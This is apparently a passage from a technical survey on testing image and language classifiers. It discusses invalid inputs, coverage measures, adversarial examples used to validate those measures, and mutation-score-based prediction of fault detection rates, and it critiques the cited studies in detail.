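A blurred 5 that people can still read has a correct label, so the classifier fails if it gives another digit. A picture of a shoe has no correct label for a digit classifier, which should reject it, for example by returning an error or passing it to a person. A classifier that can't reject inputs will label every shoe as a digit and fail, however well it reads digits.

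Mixing the two kinds of input makes accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a suite has 900 readable digits and 100 shoes, and a classifier without a reject option gets 855 of the digits right. Its accuracy is 95 per cent on the digits and 85.5 per cent on the whole suite. A second classifier that gets only 810 digits right, or 90 per cent, but rejects 90 of the shoes would score 90 per cent on the whole suite and appear better, although it is worse at reading digits.

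The result also depends on how many shoes the tester adds. If half the suite is shoes, a system that rejects everything scores 50 per cent. The results are more informative if the tester reports separately how many digits the system labels correctly, how many digits it rejects by mistake, and how many shoes it rejects.

The same lack of a correct label made the mutation scores of Shao and colleagues' out-of-distribution suites hard to interpret.

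### Whether to filter the suite

The case for removing invalid inputs is that they produce failures nobody can fix. If people can't tell whether a smudge is a 4 or a 9, retraining the classifier to call it a 4 achieves nothing. Such failures also cost money, because someone has to look at each one before discarding it.

The argument for keeping transformed and out-of-distribution inputs is that classifiers receive such inputs in use. Cameras break, lenses get dirty, and people upload the wrong picture. A suite with only clean, familiar inputs can't show how the classifier handles these cases. However, Riccio and Tonella consider tiny pixel changes more relevant to security than to everyday use, because they rarely occur naturally unless a camera malfunctions.

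To address both concerns, Dola and colleagues suggest putting an out-of-distribution detector in front of the classifier, so that unfamiliar inputs produce an error instead of a label. The tester would then use familiar inputs to test the classifier and a much wider range to test the detector. Invalid inputs would still be useful, but failures on them would no longer count as mistakes by the classifier.

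Some readable inputs, such as the black-and-white house numbers, look nothing like the training data. If the system is supposed to read any house number, rejecting them is an error. A tester who filtered the suite with the same detector that rejects them would never notice the error, because the filter would remove the images that reveal it. People's judgement is therefore a better standard for which inputs belong in the suite, even if an automatic check does most of the sorting.

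### Input Distribution Coverage

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) measures how thoroughly a suite covers the range of familiar inputs. It first filters out unfamiliar images, then uses an autoencoder to turn each remaining image into a short list of numbers, some of which correspond to recognisable features such as an object's size or position. It divides the range of each number into intervals and calculates the share of possible interval combinations that the suite includes.

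Their worked example has four pictures of simple shapes. The filter removes one that is completely black. The autoencoder describes each of the other three by five numbers, and each number's range is divided into four intervals, making 20 in total. The three pictures cover 11 of these intervals, or 55 per cent. Adding two pictures designed to fill the other nine raises coverage to 100 per cent.

The main experiments use a stricter version that counts combinations of three intervals. Six numbers with 20 intervals each give up to 160,000 combinations. The 10,000 MNIST test images cover 59 per cent of the possible ones.

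An experiment with artificial shapes shows that this measure depends on the variety of the images as well as their number. In one case, adding about 12,000 images with shapes of a new size raised coverage from 60.6 to 70.9 per cent, while adding about 221,000 images with the old sizes raised it only to 63.2 per cent.

The evidence that the measure predicts faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of mispredictions. But they built each suite in a series by adding images to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of mispredictions could fall. Almost any measure that rises with suite size would have had a correlation close to 1.

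The researchers also compared the measure with DeepCrime's mutation score. They split the MNIST test images into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. The left-leaning suite killed all the mutants that the full test set killed, and the right-leaning suite scored 93 per cent. Coverage was 36 and 33 per cent for the two halves, against 59 for the full set. A high mutation score evidently doesn't guarantee a varied suite. But part of the fall in coverage must come from having fewer images, and the researchers didn't test a random half for comparison.

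The filter has the same weakness as the earlier validators. It rejected the vast majority of MNIST and FashionMNIST images whose brightness the researchers had changed, but accepted such images for CIFAR-10. The researchers did not ask people whether the rejected images were still recognisable. If many were, testing for a common problem does not raise a suite's score on the measure.

Filtering is also slow. The most accurate filter took more than two hours to check 10,000 MNIST images, over 99 per cent of the total running time. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) provides a single tool that calculates this measure alongside neuron coverage, surprise adequacy and mutation scores, but users must still supply a trained autoencoder. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of feature combinations to generate new images, including rare ones.

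### Generating inputs that stay valid

Modern image generators can produce more realistic tests, though often at the cost of variety. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a generator that makes each image from a list of numbers, w. They moved this list towards the average list, w̄, with the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the list unchanged, and setting it to 0.5 moves the list halfway to the average, which makes the image more typical. The researchers then mixed in features of another class until the classifier's prediction changed, and asked people whether the results were valid.

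For MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 images with ψ at 1, 20 with ψ at 0.6 and 17 with ψ at 0.5. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 also reduced the measured visual diversity of the accepted images from 0.194 to 0.152. For CIFAR-10, the same change raised the number of accepted images from 13 to 17. With only 25 images per setting, the best value of ψ is uncertain.

Merabishvili and colleagues define the fault detection rate as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong, but the rates they report equal the number of valid images divided by the number of starting points tried. For MNIST with ψ at 1, 11 valid images from 504 starting points give the reported 2.18 per cent. The reported rates therefore measure how efficient the search was. An adaptive version of the search that adjusts ψ for each starting point was far more efficient on MNIST, with 15 valid images from 161 starting points,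 but barely helped on CIFAR-10.

Even a generator that almost always keeps the label can produce many false failures. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters photographs with the help of language models and an image generator. People found that 299 of 300 altered ImageNet photographs had kept their label, but they accepted only 82.7 per cent of the images that a classifier got wrong. The two figures can't describe the same 300 images, since one lost label could not lower the acceptance rate that far. Still, we should expect the rate to be lower among failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 altered images lose their label and the classifier gets 4 per cent of the others wrong. It makes about 40 real mistakes, and the 10 invalid images will probably count as failures too, so about a fifth of the reported failures are false. Testers should therefore check whether the failing images kept their label, because a random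 sample of generated images can contain a much smaller share of invalid ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether a valid image has to look real. Riccio and Tonella say it doesn't, since a heavily edited image of a dog can look unnatural and still be recognisable. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) says cartoon-like images are arguably not valid tests, even if people can identify the object. It reports separate figures for realism, label preservation and the share of images that left people unsure, so readers can apply their own standard. It also keeps ambiguous images, which Riccio and Tonella dropped.

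### Counting distinct kinds of failure

Several valid failures can still come from a single fault. In *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work on test generation for ignoring this. Their tool, SUNTest, identifies neurons that tend to be active when the classifier makes mistakes on training images. It then alters seeds to increase those neurons' output, prioritising changes that seem likely to trigger new types of fault. In tests on eight classifiers, it triggered 29.2 to 80.9 more fault types than other generators.

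SUNTest assumes that each altered image keeps its seed's label, so invalid images could also inflate this count. If a change turned a group of 5s into readable 3s, the classifier's correct answers of 3 would count as errors and might look like a new type of fault. Looking at a few images of each type would reveal this problem and take far less time than checking every failure.

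## Adversarial inputs and neuron coverage

Adversarial attacks can quickly fill a test suite with failures, because an attack can keep altering an image until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have therefore used them to check measures of test quality, by adding adversarial images to a suite and seeing whether its score rises. But the score might rise because the images are unusual, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.

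### How an attack changes an image

An attack usually starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly. A program calculates how slightly brightening each pixel would change the loss, a number that grows as the correct label becomes less likely. These rates of change, one per pixel, make up the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

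Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the products. It labels the image A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an image of class A has a total of 1. An adversarial attack darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens the others by 0.1. Each change lowers the total by only 0.002, but together they lower it by 1.57, to −0.57, and the label becomes B. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.06.

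In this example, a change of 0.064 per pixel would have reached the boundary. An attack that minimizes the change needed to succeed stops just past that point, so adversarial images often lie just across a decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) works this way, minimizing both the change and the classifier's support for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead limits the change and raises the loss as far as it can within that limit, so it can end up well past the boundary. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, so both attacks recalculate the gradient after each small step.

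### Adding adversarial images to validate a measure

The 2018 experiments on surprise adequacy are a typical example. Kim and colleagues started with the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and added 1,000 images from each of five attacks, one attack at a time. The table shows the percentage scores before and after all five additions. Boundary coverage is a variant of neuron coverage that counts outputs outside the range seen in training.

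| Measure | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood surprise coverage | 29.5 | 62.0 | 46.2 | 63.2 |
| Distance surprise coverage | 46.0 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 42.7 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Finer neuron coverage | 68.4 | 77.4 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 6.5 | 43.5 | 6.6 | 24.8 |

The researchers treated each addition as an increase in diversity. They concluded that surprise coverage agrees with the other measures except plain neuron coverage, which hardly changed.

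In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that contribute most to a network's decisions and count how many combinations of those neurons' outputs a test suite covers. They present the difference in coverage between ordinary and adversarial images as evidence that this measure reflects a suite's ability to find defects.

Like the coverage studies that Chen, Yan and colleagues checked in 2020, the surprise experiment did not control for suite size. Kim and colleagues enlarged the suites from 10,000 images to 15,000 but did not compare them with suites enlarged by 5,000 ordinary images.

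Kim and colleagues also scored images one at a time, which avoids the problem. Accuracy was lower on the more surprising ordinary test images, so surprise has some connection with natural mistakes. They then tested whether distance surprise could separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. They measured this by the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random ordinary one, which would be 50 per cent for a useless detector. The chance was 97 to 99 per cent on MNIST and 72 to 93 per cent on CIFAR-10.

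The results for likelihood surprise depended heavily on the network layer. For CW images on MNIST, the figure was 99 per cent in the first layer tested but 38 per cent in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were usually less surprising than the ordinary ones. The classifier's answers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the attack disturbed each layer.

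The researchers also used surprise to choose adversarial images for retraining. They drew 100 images from either a narrow range of low surprise values or a wider range, then measured accuracy on all the images from the same attack. On MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method, accuracy was 15.6 per cent with the narrowest range of distance surprise and 27.7 per cent with the full range, a relative gain of 77.5 per cent. With likelihood surprise, accuracy was lower with the full range (23.7 per cent) than with the narrowest (25.8 per cent). The full range gave the best result in 13 of the 23 comparisons, which included a steering program.

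One of the retraining results looks wrong. Choosing inputs from the full range of surprise should be close to choosing them at random, whichever version of surprise is used. For four of the five attacks on MNIST, the two versions give accuracies within about 4 percentage points, but for CW they give 92.6 and 13.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues don't explain this gap. They also tested the retrained models only on altered images, so these results don't show whether surprise helps to correct mistakes on unaltered ones.

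### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) questioned this use of adversarial images in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Coverage measures divide a network's possible internal responses into many small regions. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. If almost every region contains adversarial examples, a search can find failures almost anywhere, so finding them in newly covered regions doesn't show that covering those regions was useful. They concluded that earlier successes at finding faults probably came from the adversarial search and had little to do with high coverage.

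A tester can separate the effect of unusual inputs from the effect of wrong answers by adding altered inputs that the model still gets right. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Antidote or Placebo?* with language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that the model still got right or 5,000 that it got wrong. In their example, where the model compares two questions, misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't affect its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does.

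Harmless and adversarial changes to the inputs raised coverage by almost the same amount. Adversarial changes added only about 0.3 percentage points more, averaged over all measures and models. In models of Llama-2's type, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with harmless changes and 22.1 with adversarial ones. The clearest exception, in the same type of model, was plain neuron coverage with a high threshold, which rose by 1.9 points with harmless changes and 4.1 with adversarial ones.

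The extra rise was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues tested, so wrong answers may have a small effect of their own. But successful attacks may have needed larger changes to the text, which could also produce the difference.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues repeatedly altered a small group of texts to build two suites of near-duplicates, one the same size as the original suite and one larger. A good measure of variety should score the original suite highest and the smaller suite of near-duplicates lowest, and coverage did so in 26 of 33 cases. For example, boundary coverage on Llama-2 was 45.0 per cent for the original suite, 36.2 for the larger suite and 26.3 for the smaller one. Coverage was also higher for suites with better-balanced classes in 30 of 33 cases. A tester can therefore use coverage to detect that a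 suite is repetitive, even when it is large.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

If high neuron coverage makes a test suite better, raising it should expose more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by modifying the CW and PGD attacks. They added a term that favors spreading activity evenly across the neurons in a layer, so the attacks search for inputs that both fool the network and activate more neurons. They varied the weight of this term from 0 to 100,000.

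The researchers attacked four MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two networks that steer a car. The networks ranged from 478 to 563,210 neurons. All 2,095 test suites contained 100 images each, so differences in suite size can't explain the results. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its output, scaled from 0 to 1 within its layer, exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.75. At the 0.2 threshold, the new term raised coverage by an average of 17 per cent of its original value.

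For each suite, they measured three things:

- **Defects:** the share of the altered images that the network got wrong. For steering, they divided the angles into intervals of 2 degrees and treated these as classes.
- **Naturalness:** two standard scores for computer-generated images. They left out MNIST, because these scores suit natural photographs better than digits.
- **Balance:** how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes.

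They planned to calculate 64 correlations between coverage and each outcome, though they could not calculate a few, and looked for strong positive ones of at least 0.7. In the table, a positive correlation means that the outcome improved as coverage rose, and the last column is the unweighted average of the published correlations.

| Outcome | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations | Average correlation |
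|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 2 | 33 | −0.03 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | −0.27 |
| Balance | 3 | 21 | 0.13 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. The correlations best support the claim about naturalness. The average correlation between coverage and defects is close to zero, and both of the strong positive correlations come from the same digit network under the same attack. The average correlation between coverage and the balance of predictions is slightly positive.

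There is better evidence that attacks cause fewer failures when they also aim for coverage. The attacks fooled the networks 65 per cent of the time when the coverage term had no weight, and this fell steadily to 35 per cent at the highest weight. Some drop is expected, because an attack that makes only small changes has to divide them between fooling the network and raising coverage. The result matters to someone generating tests, but it doesn't show that an existing suite with high coverage is worse than one with low coverage. The researchers also counted wrong answers rather than distinct faults, so a suite that produced fewer wrong answers could still have revealed more faults.

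The drop in naturalness can be large even for a small gain in coverage. One suite with 29 per cent coverage scored 0.10 on a measure of how far the altered images are from the originals, while another with 33 per cent coverage scored 2.96. But the paper's statement that higher coverage "invariably" increased this distance is too strong, since 8 of the 32 correlations are in the opposite direction.

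The claim about bias rests mainly on a separate experiment with one MNIST network, in which images of 8s tended to activate the most neurons. The researchers altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise coverage by about 40 per cent, and the network then labelled 45 per cent of the altered images as 8s. An attack can evidently raise coverage by making other digits look more like 8s to the network. But the researchers don't report how many 8s an ordinary attack would have produced, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from pursuing coverage. They also report a balance score of 0.26 for this suite, which must be wrong because their formula gives at least 0.30 when 45 per cent of predictions fall in one class.

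They ran similar checks on test suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, which both use neuron coverage to generate tests. The DeepXplore suites showed no strong positive correlations, and the DeepTest suites showed one, which involved balance. Some driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that maximising coverage makes sense in principle. Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A picture containing both activates both neurons, so a suite with only that picture has full coverage of the pair. But the suite doesn't test how the network handles a vehicle without a stop sign, or an empty road.

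Ren and colleagues found a small benefit from using coverage to guide the search for adversarial texts when testing language models. The number of adversarial texts rose by 3.35 per cent according to their introduction, or 4.56 per cent according to their abstract. They warn that this gain may not justify the computation needed to calculate coverage for such large models.

### Measuring whole layers

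Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) responded to the criticism of neuron coverage by proposing a measure based on whole layers. For each layer, it measures how widely each neuron's outputs vary across the suite and how strongly the neurons vary together, then adds up the results for all layers. It has no threshold for counting a neuron as active.

They also tested whether the measures were reacting to harmless disturbances. They altered 1,000 test images with an attack that left the network's predictions unchanged. They argued that the full set of 10,000 ordinary images should score higher than the altered images, because the altered images were fewer and caused no new errors. Only their own measure ranked the two sets this way. They concluded that the other measures were responding to the disturbance from the attack.

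Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the measure and the test. Adding inputs to a suite can lower its layer-wise score, even though the original inputs are still there. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the inputs. If the tester starts with 5 and −5, all four inputs count and the score is 62.5. If the tester starts with 10 and −10, the other two are ignored and the score is 100.

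The effect of order is smaller on real suites but still noticeable. Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test images 20 times and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 10.4 per cent. They also found that the last layer of each network supplied more than 89 per cent of the total, so the measure gives little information about the other layers.

One objection to the test is that even failed attacks can make images more useful by moving them closer to the decision boundary. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 CIFAR-10 mutants from DeepCrime. The ordinary test images killed 44 mutants, and altered versions that left the predictions unchanged killed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but there is no sign that they are worse.

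The layer-wise measure did not solve the problem on language models either. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, its original version fell whenever they added adversarial texts, while the version that ignores reductions rose in some cases and fell in others. Neither version responded significantly more to adversarial changes than to harmless ones, and both were less reliable than most of the simpler measures at identifying suites of near-duplicates.

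### Adversarial failures and natural ones

An adversarial suite can miss faults that cause mistakes in ordinary use. Suppose a classifier's training data contained few 7s with a crossbar, so it labels them as 4s. An attack on plain 7s could produce hundreds of failures without revealing this fault. Retraining on those failures might make the classifier harder to attack but still leave it misclassifying 7s with a crossbar.

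A network can also be accurate on natural inputs but easy to attack. The MNIST network in the surprise experiments labelled 99.3 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 11.7 per cent of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. A measure that responds to the many adversarial failures could easily miss the few natural ones.

A researcher could measure how far the two kinds of failure overlap by clustering one classifier's natural and adversarial mispredictions together and counting the clusters that contain both. No study seems to have done this yet. The mutant experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest, but they report only how many mutants each suite killed, so the other suite could have killed all 44 of the mutants that the ordinary suite killed, or none of them.

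Kim and colleagues note that coverage research has focused on adversarial examples and paid little attention to ordinary mispredictions. One exception is the MNIST comparison by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, which did not support neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how well they reflect a suite's ability to detect many kinds of fault, preferably real ones. They suggest using mutants until there is a comprehensive collection of real faults.

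## Predicting how many faults a suite will reveal

A tester who knows that a suite has a mutation score of 0.8 still doesn't know whether the suite is good enough. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues convert the score into a prediction of the suite's fault detection rate, the share of a classifier's known faults that the suite reveals. Their method, TEASMA, works on unlabelled suites, so a tester can reject a poor one before paying people to label it. They posted a first version in 2023 that used only mutation scores, and in 2024 published a version in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* that compares four measures.

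### From a score to a predicted rate

The tester first runs the classifier on its training images, which already have labels, and groups similar mispredictions into clusters, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. Each cluster counts as one fault, and a suite detects that fault if it contains at least one input from the cluster. Suppose there are four clusters, and a suite has three inputs from the first, one from the second and none from the other two. The suite contains four mispredictions but detects two of the four faults, so its fault detection rate is 0.5.

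Next, the tester draws random subsets of the training images to serve as practice suites. The researchers drew 300 subsets of each size, and varied the size until some subsets revealed less than 5 per cent of the faults and others more than 95 per cent. The tester calculates an adequacy score and a fault detection rate for every subset.

The tester then looks for a curve that predicts the rate from the score. The candidates are a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential and a regression tree, which cuts the range of scores into intervals and predicts the average rate in each. The researchers limited the tree to five levels of cuts, or at most 32 intervals. They fitted each candidate to four-fifths of the subsets, checked it on the rest, and kept the one with the highest R-squared, the share of the variation in the rate that the curve accounts for.

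To judge a new suite, the tester scores it with the same mutants and settings and reads the predicted rate off the curve. Each predicted rate has a 95 per cent prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual rate for 95 out of 100 suites with that score.

Suppose a tester wants a suite that reveals at least 70 per cent of the faults. The first candidate has a predicted rate of 0.74, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.80. The lower end is below 0.70, so a cautious tester rejects the suite and adds more images. The enlarged suite has a predicted rate of 0.79, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.85, and the tester sends it for labelling. A less cautious tester would have accepted the first suite and had fewer images to label.

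### Results on eight classifiers

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested the method on eight classifiers, built from seven network designs and six image sets. They compared mutation score, the two kinds of surprise coverage and input distribution coverage. For the mutation score, they used mutants that DeepMutation++ created from the trained networks.

On the training subsets, all four measures fitted well, with an R-squared of at least 0.98. The mutation score's rank correlation with the fault detection rate depended heavily on the formula used. It was at least 0.98 on every classifier for the class-level score, between 0.45 and 0.92 for the plain score, and below 0.1 for the score averaged over inputs.

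The curves differed so much between classifiers that no single threshold would work for all of them. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 0.2 for one network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and about 0.8 for a network trained on FashionMNIST. On most classifiers, the score rose quickly as small subsets killed the easy mutants, then slowly as larger subsets continued to reveal new faults. Distance surprise coverage, by contrast, could lag behind fault detection. On two classifiers, subsets that revealed nearly every fault covered less than 40 per cent of the surprise intervals, so a tester who insisted on full coverage would label far more images than necessary.

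The researchers then used the curves to predict the rates of random subsets of the test images. The table gives the root mean square error of these predictions, a measure that gives large mistakes extra weight. The slope relates the actual rate to the rate predicted from the mutation score. With a slope of 1.2, for example, a suite with a predicted rate of 0.50 has an actual rate of about 0.60.

| Classifier | Fault clusters | Slope, mutation score | Error, mutation score | Error, distance surprise | Error, input distribution |
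|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 307 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 354 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 191 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| FashionMNIST, LeNet-4 | 512 | 1.23 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 607 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 590 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 718 | 1.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
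| ImageNet | 3,118 | 1.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Mutation score had the smallest error on six of the eight classifiers. The researchers report average errors of 0.09 for mutation score, 0.17 for distance surprise and 0.18 for input distribution coverage, although the rounded figures for distance surprise average 0.16. R-squared between predicted and actual rates was at least 0.94 for mutation score and at least 0.90 for the other two.

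A high R-squared does not guarantee useful predictions, because it measures only how closely the points follow a line. Likelihood surprise had an R-squared of 0.94 on the VGG16 network, but its slope was 8.32, so suites predicted to reveal 10 per cent of the faults revealed about 80 per cent. The researchers left likelihood surprise out of their final comparison.

### Random suites of different sizes

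All the suites in this experiment were random samples of varying size, so size could explain much of the fit, a possibility also raised in the earlier disputes over code coverage.

A tester can calculate how well size alone would predict the rate on training subsets. The sizes of the clusters determine the expected rate for a random subset of any given size, and the actual rate varies around it with a standard deviation of at most

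1 / (2√k),

where k is the number of clusters. For the MNIST network, with 307 clusters, the limit is 0.029. The curve based on mutation score had an error of 0.03 on the same kind of subset. After rounding, the limit is no higher than the reported error for any of the eight classifiers, so a tester who simply counted the images could have predicted the rate at least as well. The failure of the score averaged over inputs fits this explanation, because that score doesn't grow with the suite.

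The test subsets are better evidence for mutation score. The eight-layer CIFAR-10 network mispredicted 5 per cent of its training images and 15 per cent of its test images, so a test subset should reveal more faults than a training subset of the same size. A predictor based on size would miss this difference. Test images probably also kill more mutants, because more of them lie near a decision boundary. If so, the mutation score would rise along with the fault detection rate. Input distribution coverage had larger errors, which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute to its ignoring the classifier.

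### Which faults count towards the actual rate

To find a test suite's actual fault detection rate, the researchers assigned each mispredicted test image to the nearest cluster of training images. They counted only the clusters that received at least one image from the full test set, so the full test set has a rate of 1 by definition, no matter how many of the known faults it misses.

This choice can make a correct prediction look too low. The MNIST network made about 400 mistakes on its 10,000 test images. If these fell at random among 307 clusters of equal size, about 224 clusters would receive at least one. A random half of the test images would contain about 200 mistakes from about 147 clusters, which is 48 per cent of all 307 known faults but 66 per cent of the 224 that the full test set reveals. A method that correctly predicted 0.48 would therefore appear to underestimate, with a slope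 of 1.37.

Distance surprise and input distribution coverage had slopes of 1.46 and 1.45 on MNIST, so the way of counting may explain most of their apparent error there. Mutation score's slope of 1.21 corresponds to a prediction of about 0.54 for the same suite. If this rough calculation is right, mutation score came closer partly because it overestimated the share of known faults that the suite reveals.

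The assignment rule also hides new faults. If the classifier fails on a test image for a reason that never affected a training image, the rule still assigns the mistake to the nearest cluster and counts it as the detection of an old fault.

### How far to trust the interval

The prediction intervals are narrow because they describe the scatter among training subsets. On MNIST, an error of 0.03 among those subsets implies an interval of about 0.06 on either side of the prediction. The error on test subsets was 0.12, so many actual rates must have fallen outside their intervals. The researchers don't report how many did.

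Most of this error comes from the slope. If the actual rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a slope of 1.21 alone would produce an error of 0.10. In the worked example, the rejected suite with a predicted rate of 0.74 would have had an actual rate of about 0.90, above the interval's upper end of 0.80, so the tester would have paid for more labels than the target required.

Seven of the eight classifiers had slopes above 1, which means the predicted rates were too low, the safer kind of mistake. The exception was the LeNet-5 network for SVHN, with a slope of 0.95, where a suite with a predicted rate of 0.72 would have had an actual rate of about 0.68. A tester with some labelled test data could estimate a classifier's slope and correct for it.

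### Skewed, shifted and adversarial suites

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that the new suite resembles the training data. They also tried subsets with equal numbers of images from each class, which gave slightly lower correlations. They did not test skewed, shifted or attacked suites.

The method would probably underestimate how many faults a skewed suite reveals. By the earlier calculation, a suite of 1,000 images with 80 per cent from one class can have the same class-level mutation score as an even suite of about 330, so the method would give both the same prediction. Suppose that the faults are spread evenly over ten classes and that each affects seven of 60,000 training images. The even suite of 330 would then reveal about 4 per cent of the faults and the skewed suite about 9 per cent.

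For adversarial suites, the prediction can be wrong in the other direction, and by much more. Shao and colleagues' four strong suites contain no mispredictions, so their fault detection rate is zero, yet they usually had higher mutation scores than random suites. A tester who applied TEASMA to a suite built this way would predict a high fault detection rate, even though the suite reveals no faults.

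The researchers argue that a shift in the data is not a serious limitation, because if the shift makes the classifier inaccurate, the developers should retrain the classifier and the quality of the suite no longer matters. But TEASMA's main advantage is that it works before anyone has labelled the suite, when the tester can't yet measure the accuracy. A moderate shift could also change the relation between mutants and faults while leaving accuracy acceptable.

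The same problem could arise if testers used the prediction to choose inputs, as the researchers suggest. A search for images that raise the mutation score might find many that kill mutants and few that the classifier gets wrong. The curve describes random suites, so testers would have to recheck it on suites chosen by the search.

### When clusters are poor stand-ins for faults

The fault detection rate also depends on how finely the algorithm divides the mispredictions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found 307 clusters among 2,218 mispredictions of their MNIST network, or about seven per cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' clusters for another MNIST network averaged about 109 mispredictions each.

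A random suite with one-sixtieth of the images has an 84 per cent chance of including at least one image from a cluster of 109, but only an 11 per cent chance for a cluster of seven. The same suite could therefore have a fault detection rate of 0.84 or 0.11, depending on the clustering.

The researchers checked the clusters with the silhouette score, which compares an input's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. A score of 1 is ideal, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap. The average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, but the researchers had chosen the clustering settings that maximised this score, so high scores were likely. They also inspected the features of the images in each cluster and found consistent patterns in most clusters. Both checks show that the images in a cluster look alike, but similar images can fail for different reasons.

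The method is also harder to apply to a very accurate network. A network with 99.9 per cent accuracy on 60,000 training images makes only 60 mistakes, which would form about eight clusters of seven, so each fault would change the rate by 0.12 or more. A network that fits its training images perfectly has no mispredictions to cluster, so a tester would need a separate labelled set to use the method.

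### The cost of mutants

Mutation score gave the best predictions but was the slowest measure, taking about five times as long as distance surprise and eight times as long as input distribution coverage. The researchers estimate that their whole experiment would have taken five months on one graphics processor. They recommend mutation score for critical systems such as self-driving cars, and input distribution coverage where speed matters more.

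These times are for post-training mutants. Pre-training mutants from DeepCrime took about 150 times as long on one small network, and their scores did not correlate better with faults. That result supports using post-training mutants to predict the rate, but it comes from a single classifier.

*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes Mure, a tool that runs post-training mutants faster. A mutant altered only in its last layer produces the same results as the original in every earlier layer, so Mure calculates those results once and reuses them. If a network has five equally slow layers and a tester has ten mutants of the last one, running every mutant in full means calculating 50 layers for each input. Mure calculates the first four layers once and the last layer ten times, for a total of 14.

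Mure cut the running time by an average of 44.5 per cent over seven networks, with a range of 16 to 76 per cent, and didn't change the mutation scores. It saves no time on mutants altered in the first layer, and it can save little on pre-training mutants because retraining changes weights throughout the network.

Ghanbari and colleagues compared Mure with two faster tools that approximate the score. DM# runs one mutant from each group of similar ones. It saved 64 per cent of the time, with an error in the score that averaged 3.3 per cent and reached 12.9 per cent. BSS runs the mutants only on inputs near the decision boundary. It saved 89 per cent of the time, with an error that averaged 5.0 per cent and reached 19.1 per cent.

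Even a small error in the score could matter for TEASMA. On the VGG16 network, the fault detection rate rises from about 0.2 to 1 as the score rises from 0.8 to its maximum. If that maximum is 1, the rate rises four times as fast as the score on average, so an error of 0.04 in the score would shift the prediction by about 0.16. A tester could reduce this risk by using the same shortcut to fit the curve and to score the new suite, since a consistent error would then cancel out.

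### Finding faults without mutants

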